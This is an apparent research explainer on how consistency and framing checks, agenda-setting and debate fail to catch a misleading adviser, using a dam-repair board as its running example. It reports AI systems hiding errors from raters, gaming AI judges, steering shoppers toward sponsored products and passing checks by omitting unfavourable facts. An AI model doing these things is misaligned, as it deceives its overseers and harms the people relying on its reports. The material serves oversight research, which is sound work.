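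Researchers could test this by repeating the land negotiation with four groups of owners. Two groups would hear the truth and two would hear the palter, and the wording would differ within each pair without changing the meaning. In the original experiment, 8% of owners who heard the palter realised that the buyer planned commercial development. If about 8% realised this in both palter groups, the owners' judgements would pass a framing check even though roughly nine in ten of them had missed the plan.

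## What if the judge was given the wrong question?

An adviser can mislead the water board without hiding any facts. Suppose the board has the full inspection record, including the crack, and the adviser asks which of two repairs to fund. The board compares them carefully and picks one. It would pick the same one however the report was worded, so the decision passes a framing check. But removing the dam would have been better than either repair, and the adviser didn't include that option.

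In J(E, q, f), this mistake is in the question q, which the check deliberately holds fixed, so the check doesn't test for it. More evidence may not help either, because a judge who knows every relevant fact will normally still answer the question she was given.

The simplest mistake is to leave out an option. Suppose the board would value removal at 80 points, the stronger repair at 60 and the cheaper repair at 50. If it is offered only the two repairs, it will pick the stronger one, which is the best option on the list but 20 points worse than removal.

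Sometimes the list is complete but the criterion is wrong. The board may correctly choose repair if the adviser asks which plan costs least, but removal if the adviser asks which plan leaves the village downstream safest. Rewording either question without changing its criterion would not change the board's answer.

The board may also be working on the wrong problem. Suppose the town is short of water and the adviser asks the board what to do about the leaking dam, but most of the water is lost through old pipes under the streets. The board could consider every plan for the dam, judge each one by a sensible standard, and still leave the town short of water.

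### Errors of the third kind

Statistics textbooks describe two kinds of error in hypothesis testing: detecting an effect that isn't there, and missing one that is. In *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, Kimball (1957) added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem". He took most of his examples from his own consulting work.

In one of them, an engineer studying corrosion wanted to estimate the average size of some particles and how much the sizes varied. He showed a busy statistician 19 figures, from 25.6 down to 0.7, and explained that his method could not measure anything smaller. The statistician gave him a paper on making such estimates when the smallest values are missing from a sample. But the engineer had let the particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage of them were larger than each of the 19 sizes. His data were these percentages,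 not a sample of particle sizes, so he needed a different method.

The engineer could have phrased his request a dozen ways and received the same paper each time. He found the mistake only because one of his calculations fell far outside the range of a table in the paper. In another of Kimball's cases, a researcher got the wrong advice over the telephone, and the error was discovered because he later ran into the statistician at a seminar.

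Kimball blamed poor communication. A researcher may think a full explanation would waste time, and the statistician may not learn enough about the subject to notice that something is wrong. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* suggests another cause, which is that many statisticians replace the researcher's question with a mathematically easier one. An AI adviser might do something similar if it can calculate the cost of a repair precisely but only guess at the effect on the village.

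Nobody knows how common these errors are. Kimball pointed out that people hear only about the ones that someone corrects. *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind* (Mitroff and Featheringham, 1974) treats the error as a probability, the chance that someone has solved a different problem from the one that needed solving. A statistician can calculate the chances of a false alarm or a miss from a test's design and a few assumptions, but to calculate the probability of having solved the wrong problem, she would also need to know which other problems she might have been solving.

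### The power to set the agenda

Whoever chooses the options can gain a lot by leaving out a popular one. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, modelled votes on public spending in which voters can only accept an official's proposal or get a fallback, such as last year's budget. Suppose most voters want to spend $50 million on the dam, and dislike overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $20 million, they will accept a proposal of almost $80 million, because it is closer to $50 million than the fallback is. If the fallback is no spending, they will accept almost $100 million.

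Romer and Rosenthal note that the law generally fixes the fallback, so the official cannot make it worse. An AI adviser may have more freedom if it chooses both the plan and the alternative the board compares it with.

An adviser can even steer a board that considers every option, by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose the three members of a board rank the options as follows:

- Member A: repair, replace, remove
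- Member B: replace, remove, repair
- Member C: remove, repair, replace

Members A and C prefer repair to replacement, A and B prefer replacement to removal, and B and C prefer removal to repair, so each option loses to one of the others by two votes to one. Suppose the chair puts two options to a vote, then puts the winner against the remaining option.

| First vote | Option added in the second vote | Result if members vote for the option they prefer each time | Result if members look ahead |
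|---|---|---|---|
| Repair or replace | Remove | Remove | Replace |
| Replace or remove | Repair | Repair | Remove |
| Remove or repair | Replace | Replace | Repair |

If members vote for the option they prefer each time, the option that enters last always wins. In the top row, members who look ahead can see that repair would lose to removal in the second vote, while replacement would beat it. Member A therefore votes for replacement over repair, her favourite, to avoid removal. Voting this way changes which order produces which result, but the chair can still get any of the three.

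Rewording changes none of these votes. Member A prefers repair to replacement however anyone describes them, and the other members' preferences are just as stable. The final decision would also pass a framing check, as long as the chair kept the same order each time.

The chair's power depends on the members' rankings forming a cycle like this one. If three members each ranked three options at random, a cycle would appear only one time in 18. Without a cycle, one option beats both of the others, and it wins whatever the order of the votes if members vote for what they prefer. Cycles are a bigger danger when options differ in several respects, such as cost and safety, and can vary by small amounts. Richard McKelvey proved that an agenda can then lead a majority to almost any outcome. But Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that steering a vote towards the centre of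 opinion is much easier than steering it away, and that plausible agendas will probably end near the centre.

### The flying club

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes the best-known attempt to use this power on a real group. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda, and they used it to steer the decision toward their own preferences.

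Their method involved votes between sets of options, which can eliminate an option that would beat each of the others in a direct vote. On a board of five, for example, two members most want to repair a dam, two most want to remove it, and one most wants to replace it. The first four all put replacement second, so it would beat either of the other plans by three votes to two. But if the chair first asks whether to build a new dam or deal with the old one, and members vote to keep their favourite plan available, four of the five will choose to deal with the old dam, eliminating replacement before the board has compared it with repair or removal.

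The members might not vote that way. If each voted to rule out her least favourite plan, all five would choose the new dam. A chair therefore has to predict how members will choose between sets of plans, and Plott and Levine's model gives each member a probability of following each rule.

One meeting could not show that the agenda made the difference, since the same fleet might have won anyway. Plott and Levine therefore ran voting experiments in the laboratory and concluded that the club's decision could not be dismissed as accidental. But they wrote that nobody yet knew in which circumstances an agenda matters so much. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up, says the effect was clear in experiments where committee members could barely talk to each other.

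If members could talk to each other, they might discover that nearly all of them would accept a new dam. A framing check could make that discovery less likely because it collects each member's verdict separately.

### Changing what the vote is about

An adviser that is losing on one question can try to get the board to decide a different one. The political scientist William Riker called this heresthetic, and illustrated it with twelve stories in *The art of political manipulation* (1986). In one, Abraham Lincoln asks Stephen Douglas during their debates whether the people of a territory could keep slavery out before statehood. Douglas would lose support in the South if he said yes and in Illinois if he said no.

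In applying Riker's ideas to campaigns for merging local councils, Drew, Endo and Noguchi distinguish rhetoric, the art of persuading people, from heresthetic, which exploits attitudes people already hold so that a losing side can win. Suppose three of the five board members oppose a new dam because of its price. The adviser may never persuade them that the price is reasonable, but if two of them care more about local jobs than about money, it can make the decision about jobs and win four votes to one. If every version of the report is about jobs, a framing check won't detect the switch.

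Changing the dimension of a choice isn't always manipulation. If the board had been comparing plans on cost alone, someone who brought up the village's safety would also be changing the dimension, and the board should be grateful. Drew and colleagues describe a less welcome use, concluding that good timing and careful control of the dimensions can sideline disputes about the evidence.

### When an AI system chooses the options

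People already ask AI systems to list their options. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a shopper who asks a model what to buy gets a short list of brands, and can hardly choose a brand she never considers. The list can change when she repeats the request, so asking several times may turn up options that one answer left out, but not those the model never offers.

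An AI system can also steer a choice by deciding what to ask the customer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16. When the shopping agent asked neutral questions, a model picked the sponsored product 40% of the time. When the agent asked a question designed to favour the sponsor, this rose to 70%. That question made the choice worse in 12 cases and better in none.

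The agent kept to the shopper's budget in every case, so a real shopper might not have noticed anything wrong. Mentioning the platform's commercial incentive made no difference by itself. The agent still nearly always asked about both features that distinguished the products, and the choices stayed the same. The experiment involved no human shoppers, who might have volunteered the information the agent failed to ask for.

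In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested missing options more directly. They took 307 moral dilemmas with two options each and added a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the additions about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Choi and colleagues also warn that their description of the task may have favoured the additions. Even so, anyone who preferred a compromise could not choose it in the original version.

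The result may not apply to dams, because in the dilemmas taken from human stories, people and models rarely chose the additions when the conflict was about safety and security.

Fifteen language models also judged the dilemmas, and their choices depended much more than people's did on who had written the additions. On average, the models chose an addition 41% of the time when a person had written it and 82% when GPT-5 had. For people, the figures were 60% and 62%. GPT-5 and the human writers had worked on different dilemmas, which may explain part of the models' preference. But people judged the same dilemmas and showed almost no difference, so I would be wary of letting one AI system choose from a list that another has written.

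AI systems also summarise what people say in public consultations. If an assembly then votes on proposals drawn from the summary, a view the summary omits may never reach the ballot. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that AI summaries of European Parliament debates were less faithful to speakers of languages with less digital text, even when the models worked from official translations.

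The bias can also favour minorities. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group from its members' opinions. It was better than human mediators at finding common ground, and its first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. After members criticised the drafts, the revised statements tended to give minority views too much weight. Members still approved of the revised statements more, so their approval was a poor guide to how accurately a statement represented the group.

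### Could a wider framing check include other questions?

Perhaps the board just tried too few framings. If it considered "Which repair should we fund?" in one version of the report and "What should we do about the dam?" in another, somebody might well think of removing the dam.

Changing the question would be a useful check, but it would need a different rule for passing, because the verdict often should change too. A board can pick one plan as the cheapest and another as the safest without contradicting itself, so a rule that required the same answer to both questions would reject good judgements.

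Adding one option at a time makes the results easier to interpret. Suppose the board has chosen the stronger repair over the cheaper one, and a checker adds removal to the list. If the board keeps its choice, leaving out removal probably did no harm. If it switches to removal, the original question left out an option the board prefers. If it switches to the cheaper repair, adding removal has changed how the board compares the two repairs.

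A new option can change how people see the old ones, which may explain this last result. Choi and colleagues cite an experiment on the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one stranger instead of several. People were much less willing to intervene when they could also sacrifice themselves.

An open question such as "What should we do about the dam?" still relies on the board to think of removing it, which the board may never have considered. Specialists can help, but *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* describes how consultants tend to see a problem in terms of their own trade. One consultant might blame the structure of an organisation, while an industrial engineer might blame the flow of materials.

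Asking more people therefore helps only if they think differently. Suppose each of five advisers has a 30% chance of suggesting removal. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one suggests it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If they all had the same training, so that either all of them suggest it or none do, the probability is still 30%. Five copies of the same AI model could be closer to the second case.

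AI systems seem to be good at suggesting options. In Choi and colleagues' study, evaluators compared pairs of options by different writers. Among the options that changed the terms of a dilemma, GPT-5's won 68% of their comparisons on average, and the human-written ones won 24%. On feasibility alone, the two were almost level, at about 44% and 43%. The human writers had graduate-level education but no particular expertise in the dilemmas, so an experienced dam engineer might have done better on a question about dams.

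*The Empty Chair* (2025) reports a trial in which an AI system raised questions on behalf of people missing from a student policy discussion. One delegate said the questions were general and some were already on the group's list. Another worried that an assembly might use such a tool as a poor substitute for inviting the missing people, and suggested that the tool just raise missing points without claiming to speak for anyone. The water board could use a model this way, but it should also ask the people who live below the dam.

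## What is a pass worth when the presenter knows about the check?

An adviser that knows the water board will compare wordings can write its report to pass that check. An AI system can come to do the same without planning to, if its training rewards reports that pass. How much a pass is worth then depends partly on how much it was worth before anyone tried to get one.

### Consistency and correctness when nobody games the check

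In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They asked language models logically related questions about future events and checked the answers against ten rules. The paraphrase rule, the closest to a framing check, requires the same probability for two wordings of one question. The negation rule requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Under the more demanding conditional rule, a forecaster that gives a severe flood a 10% chance, and gives the dam a 20% chance of failing if there is one, must give a 2% chance to both happening.

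Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's stated probabilities. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. These are some of the correlations between the two:

| Rule | Questions from prediction markets | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
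| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Either-or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Consistency on the conditional rule predicted accuracy very well, but consistency on the paraphrase rule predicted it only moderately on one set of questions and hardly at all on the other.

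The 0.92 correlation compares forecasters with each other, so it could help the board choose an adviser, but it doesn't show that a particular consistent forecast is right. Paleka and colleagues also warn that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation. They note that they tested a limited set of models, all from 2024 or earlier, and cite another study that found little or no correlation between paraphrase consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. That is roughly what one would expect, since someone who believes a misconception will repeat it in any wording.

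A decent counterargument is that a model's made-up answers will probably change from one attempt to the next, while correct answers it has learned will stay the same. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses this argument to explain why training a model only to answer paraphrased questions consistently also raised its accuracy on trivia questions, from 51.5% to 61.0%. The paper acknowledges that some answers were still consistent but wrong.

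Those answers should worry an overseer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected a model's default answer and 15 randomly sampled answers to each of many science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong in the same way. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

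Tan and colleagues then tried a detector based on disagreement among the samples. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost by definition, because there was no disagreement to detect. The samples were also all answers to the same wording, so a framing check might have caught some of these errors.

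The trend with model size seems more important. Imagine a small model that makes 20 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones in every 100 answers, and a large model that makes 5 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones. The large model is more accurate, but two-thirds of its errors are self-consistent, compared with a third of the small model's. If advisers improve like this, repetition will fail to reveal a growing share of their remaining errors. Asking a different model may help, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error.

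### A consistency test that any feature can pass

Research from 2022 and 2023 shows how little consistency may require. Researchers wanted to find out what knowledge a language model contains by reading its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In a method called contrast-consistent search, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to turn these numbers into a probability that a statement is true. They didn't label the statements as true or false. They trained the probe only to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, and to avoid probabilities near 0.5. They hoped that few features other than truth would meet both requirements.

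Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature fits. Take any property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. Let the probe give probability p⁺ = h to the version of the question that ends in "yes", and p⁻ = 1 − h to the version that ends in "no". The training method penalises two faults:

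- Inconsistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- Hedging: the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻, squared, which is 0 because one of them is always 0.

The probe gets a perfect score, and all it has learned to do is count letters.

The theorem shows that such probes exist, but training might never find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and many of the probes learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion.

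Internal coherence maximisation, a later and stronger test, looks for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and help the model predict one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that it reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. But *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) repeats the basic objection that any yes-or-no variable should be expected to show this kind of consistency.

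*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods, including one that resembles internal coherence maximisation but needs less compute. In the test data, a feature other than truth stood out, such as whether a character agreed with a solution to a maths problem. Most methods picked up whichever feature stood out most. None was reliable, and combining several predictors only partly solved the problem.

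A framing check on the water board has a similar gap. A board that approves whatever the adviser recommends will pass every time, because it is following a consistent rule.

### Where the presenter's effort goes

A simple model shows how a presenter might respond to the check. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let the board's approval be

c + fw,

where c is the effect of the report's content, w is the effect of its wording, and f is +1 in the flattering version and −1 in the unflattering one. The board approves if the total is above zero. The two versions differ by 2w, whatever c is. A plan gets approval in both versions only if c is greater than w.

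Suppose the full inspection record gives c = −4, so a neutral and complete report would lead to refusal. With one unit of effort, the adviser can add 2 points to w by improving the phrasing, or 1 point to c by selecting more convenient facts. Without a check, the adviser needs slightly more than 2 units of effort to avoid refusal, all on phrasing. With a check, phrasing is counterproductive because whatever it adds to one version it takes away from the other, so the adviser needs slightly more than 4 units, all on selection.

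The check has doubled the effort needed to mislead the board, and some advisers will presumably give up, which is a real benefit. But an adviser that makes the extra effort now submits a worse report, because it leaves out the unfavourable inspections. Without the check, the board would have received the full record in flattering words, and a careful member could have found those inspections. Against a determined adviser, the check could leave the board worse off than having no check.

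How realistic this is depends mostly on how hard each method of manipulation is. If leaving out a fact takes no effort, the check doesn't make manipulation harder and only changes how the presenter does it. The effects of content and wording also won't add up this neatly in practice.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with a forecaster that used GPT-4o-mini. For each question, the forecaster also asked the model logically related questions, adjusted all the answers until they were consistent, and reported the adjusted answer to the original question. Adjusting for negation and paraphrase made the forecaster more consistent on both, and repeating the adjustment helped further. But it did not become reliably more consistent under rules it hadn't adjusted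 for, or reliably more accurate.

They also point out that a forecaster could pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to everything. It would fail the conditional check, which tracked accuracy best, because that check requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the forecaster would answer 0.5. A framing check is closer to the paraphrase check.

### What training for agreement does

Training can change a model much more than a one-off adjustment can. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes training a model that reads medical images to give the same answer to rephrased questions. When consistency was the only goal, the model learned to answer yes to every question, whatever the image showed. Its accuracy dropped to chance, yet it would have passed any framing check. The researchers fixed this by also rewarding correct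 answers, which an overseer without an answer key can't do.

Something similar can happen when developers reward a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that gave 0 as its final answer to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel. Its working contained the correct answers, but 0 earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that agreement rose much faster under this kind of reward than under training with true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says such training can help at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels.

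But it often works well, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain why convincingly in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Training adjusts a model on many problems at once. Correct labels push it in a shared direction, while wrong labels on different problems push it in unrelated directions that mostly cancel out. Even on problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, the combined adjustment usually made the right answer more likely.

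Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting the true labels of maths problems. Reversing up to 30% of them at random did not change the direction of learning, but reversing the same share by one rule for all the problems, based on answer length, destroyed it. They conclude that whether the errors have something in common matters more than how many there are.

If this carries over from maths, it is bad news for oversight. Honest mistakes in a hundred dam reports may well cancel out, but if an adviser is trying to get the dams approved, its errors will all favour approval. Those errors resemble the reversals that followed a rule.

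Rewarding approval directly seems riskier still. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school maths problems, using a fixed AI judge's estimate of how likely each answer was to be correct as the reward. On new problems, the share of answers that one judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of all answers that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Another judge accepted an answer in which a model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

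Better judges were harder to fool. When Wang used a larger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. The judge doesn't fully explain the lack of improvement in accuracy, because the smaller of the two models Wang trained didn't detectably improve even when rewarded for correct answers, although the larger one did.

Wang's judges saw only one wording of their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a framing check would have worked. It might have caught some of the wrong answers, but the children's drawings would have added up to 31 in every version.

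### How training can reward a hidden failure

A system can learn to pass without knowing that there is a check. RLHF trains a system on human ratings, but raters often see only part of what it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences. In one example, an assistant can try to install software and can suppress error messages, and a rater reads the log. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the assistant may have hidden a failure or never tried.

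An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. The installation works half the time, and success gains the user 10 points. A visible failure loses 4 points, and a hidden one loses 6 because nobody knows to fix it. Not trying scores 0.

- An assistant that shows its errors is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 points on average.
- An assistant that hides them is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 points.
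- If the rater thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability p, she rates it at −6p. The assistant that hides its errors then gets an average rating of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6p = 5 − 3p.

Hiding errors earns the better rating when 5 − 3p is more than 3, that is, when p is below two-thirds. A rater who considers the two explanations equally likely would give an assistant that hides its errors 3.5, so training would teach the assistant to hide them.

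Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases in which the same events always look the same to the rater. If training settles on behaviour that isn't the best, and the best behaviour would not have earned the top rating, the learned behaviour must show at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the rater overestimates the system's work by more than they would have with the best behaviour, and the system gets a better rating. The other is overjustification, where the system corrects the rater's underestimates at the expense of doing useful work. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much she did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

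Neither definition mentions intentions. The assistant doesn't have to want to deceive anyone, or have any idea what the rater believes, because training reinforces the behaviour that got better ratings. This may be how the shopping assistant learned to recommend a vacuum cleaner without mentioning that it knew nothing about the filter.

Adding a framing check to the ratings wouldn't help much, because every version of the log would omit the same error.

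A more promising idea is to tell the training algorithm what the rater could see. In four simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck. But several sets of values can fit the same feedback, and some of them would still reward hiding errors.

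Lang and Forré develop the idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators watching a video sometimes thought it was holding the ball. If the algorithm accounted for an evaluator's mistaken belief, it could treat her approval as approval of grasping and stop rewarding the hovering. Their work is purely theoretical, and the method needs a good account of what people believe. They suggest that other AI models might help provide one.

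### How much confidence a pass adds

The board can calculate what a pass is worth if it knows how often sound and misleading presentations pass. Say that 70% of presentations are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the misleading ones pass. The probability that a presentation is sound, given that it passed, is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.72 = 87.5%.

A pass has raised the board's confidence from 70% to 87.5%. If advisers learn to pass the check, the 30% figure goes up:

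| Misleading presentations that pass | Probability that a presentation that passed is sound |
|---|---|
| 30% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 80.8% |
| 70% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 70.0% |
| 100% | 67.7% |

Once misleading presentations pass as often as sound ones, neither a pass nor a failure helps the board judge whether a presentation is sound. In the first row, a presentation that fails has only a 25% chance of being sound, but in the fourth row it has a 70% chance, the same as before the check. In the last row, a pass slightly lowers the chance that a presentation is sound, because some sound presentations fail when the decision is close, while a sufficiently one-sided one never fails.

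A board gets false assurance if it measured the 30% pass rate for misleading presentations before its advisers knew about the check. It will go on believing that a presentation that passes has an 87.5% chance of not being misleading. Out of 100 presentations, it expects 72 to pass, including 9 misleading ones. If misleading presentations now pass 90% of the time, 90 will pass, and 27 of them will be misleading. The board could notice that more presentations are passing, but it might easily conclude that its advisers have improved.

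The presentations may have improved. If some advisers are put off because misleading the board has become harder, the share of sound presentations might rise from 70% to 80%. The board would still learn nothing about a particular presentation from the fact that it passed, but any presentation would be more likely to be sound than before. The board can't measure this benefit by counting passes, and would have to compare a sample of reports with the full records behind them.

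### Would secret or random wordings help?

The board could keep its wordings secret or choose them at random, so the adviser can't prepare for them. For training forecasters, Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing a random selection of checks for each question, or having a second AI system write checks it expects the forecaster to fail. They didn't test either idea, and there seems to be no published test of secret wordings against a presenter that is trying to pass.

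Related work suggests that deliberately searching for inconsistent judgements finds many more of them than random testing does. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating the position doesn't change who should win, but it sometimes changed the program's evaluation a lot. A search designed to find these failures found up to nine times more than random sampling did. But even when a position produced no failure, the program's evaluation of it could still be wrong.

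Random wordings would help the board in the same limited way. Suppose 10% of possible wordings change the verdict on a misleading report, and 2% change it on a sound one because of close calls and noise. If the board tries 20 random wordings and the results are independent, about 12% of misleading reports and 67% of sound ones will pass. A pass now raises the board's confidence that a report is sound from 70% to 93%.

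If the misleading reports rely on selected facts and no wording changes the verdict, all of them pass, while a third of the sound ones fail. A pass then lowers the board's confidence that a report is sound to 61%. Testing more wordings makes a pass better evidence of soundness if the misleading reports rely on wording, but worse evidence if they rely on selected facts, and the board may not know which kind it faces.

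In the model with c and w, unpredictable wordings also give the adviser a reason to build in a margin. If the board's own wordings could lower approval by up to 3 points, the adviser needs c to be above 3 rather than just above 0. Starting from −4, it needs slightly more than 7 units of selection instead of slightly more than 4. More advisers will give up, but those that continue will submit more one-sided reports.

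A check is also hard to keep secret from an adviser that submits hundreds of reports, because each pass or failure gives it a clue. Training makes this worse. Wang's models learned to satisfy their judges from the scores alone, without seeing the judges' instructions. A secret check will probably last longer if developers never train on it. Even then, a developer that repeatedly discards models that fail and releases those that pass is slowly selecting for the ability to pass.

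Unexpected questions may be more useful against lies than against omissions. Fluri and colleagues assume that consistent answers are easier to give when telling the truth. An adviser that has invented an inspection has to keep the made-up details consistent however the board asks about them. An adviser that reports four real inspections and leaves out six doesn't have this problem, because the inspections it describes took place.

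## Does a second presenter arguing the other side solve the problem?

The water board could hire a second adviser who wants the plan refused. The first adviser reports the four favourable inspections and leaves out the six unfavourable ones, but the second has a strong incentive to report those six. Even if the board takes both reports at face value, it ends up 20% confident that the plan is sound, the same figure it would have reached from the full record.

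Courts work roughly this way, with a second presenter arguing the other side. AI researchers have proposed a similar method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner.

### When competition brings out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out everything relevant. In their model, the judge can verify the information that presenters provide. A sophisticated judge who knows which facts matter and what the presenter wants may not need a second presenter, because she can draw the right conclusion from what the presenter leaves out. For a less sophisticated or less well informed judge, competition is not generally enough. But it can reduce or even remove her need for suspicion and prior knowledge if the parties'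 interests are sufficiently opposed, or if she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

A second presenter matters most for a board that has never thought about people building homes below the dam, because that presenter can bring the subject up.

Competition can also change which evidence the presenters create. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor chooses a test that leads the judge to convict 60 of 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can order tests too.

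1. The defence lawyer orders a test that identifies one guilty defendant for certain. Of the other 59, 29 are guilty. This is just under half, so the judge acquits them all, and convictions fall from 60 to 1.
2. The prosecutor orders a test that clears one innocent defendant. Exactly half of the remaining 58 are guilty, so the judge convicts them, and convictions rise to 59.
3. The defence lawyer identifies another guilty defendant, and convictions fall to 2. The prosecutor clears another innocent one, and they rise to 58.

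One side always gains by revealing a little more, until the judge knows the truth about everyone and convicts the 30 who are guilty. *Competition in Persuasion*, a 2011 working paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica, proves a general version of this result for presenters who choose their tests at the same time. If the presenters' interests are directly opposed, full disclosure is the only stable outcome under some technical conditions.

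The proof assumes that each presenter can add any information to what the other has revealed. This isn't true of a defence lawyer who can't afford a forensic test, or of an adviser without access to the dam. In the version published under the same title, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) conclude that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general, and they identify the condition on the available tests that guarantees competition won't reduce what the judge learns. According to the working paper, competing presenters can also fail to coordinate and reveal different information than they would have together, which can leave the judge worse off.

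In a laboratory experiment also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) compared one presenter with two competing presenters who revealed information in turn. The two together revealed more, as measured by the receiver's chance of guessing correctly, but still fell well short of full disclosure.

### What the opponent has to know, want and get across

For a second adviser to correct an omission, three things have to be true:

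- The opponent knows the missing fact and can prove it.
- The opponent gains by revealing it.
- The judge can weigh it against everything else.

An opponent who knows only some of the unfavourable facts may still change the board's decision. If the opponent knows about three of the six unfavourable inspections, the board is 67% confident in the plan (odds of 2 to 1). That is below the 75% it requires, so it refuses the plan. If the opponent knows about only two, the board is 80% confident and approves it.

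Two copies of the same AI model may have information about exactly the same inspections and share the same gaps. If neither has learned to consider what happens downstream, the debate will not mention it, even if they disagree strongly about the concrete. Using a different model as the opponent should help. Tan and colleagues found that one model repeated only about a tenth of another's consistent errors, which is encouraging, although those errors were wrong answers to trivia and science questions rather than omissions.

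Opponents can also share an interest in leaving something out. Suppose two contractors compete to repair the dam. Each will expose the weaknesses of the other's plan, but neither will suggest removing the dam, because both would lose the work. The board might hear a long and honest argument about repairs and become more confident that the dam needs one, even though neither contractor compared repair with removal.

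Giving both sides equal time can also hide the proportion of favourable results. Suppose each adviser may describe only three inspections. On the record with four favourable results and six unfavourable ones, the board hears three of each and ends at 50%. It would also end at 50% on a record with 27 favourable results and three unfavourable ones. The opponent has kept the board from reaching 94%, but the board still lacks the proportion it needed. The advisers could fix this by making claims about the whole record, such as "27 of the 30 inspections were favourable", as long as the other side could check and challenge the number.

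### The debate game and the 2018 image experiment

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other. Both systems receive a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out what the other got wrong or left out. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim that Irving and colleagues treat as something to test.

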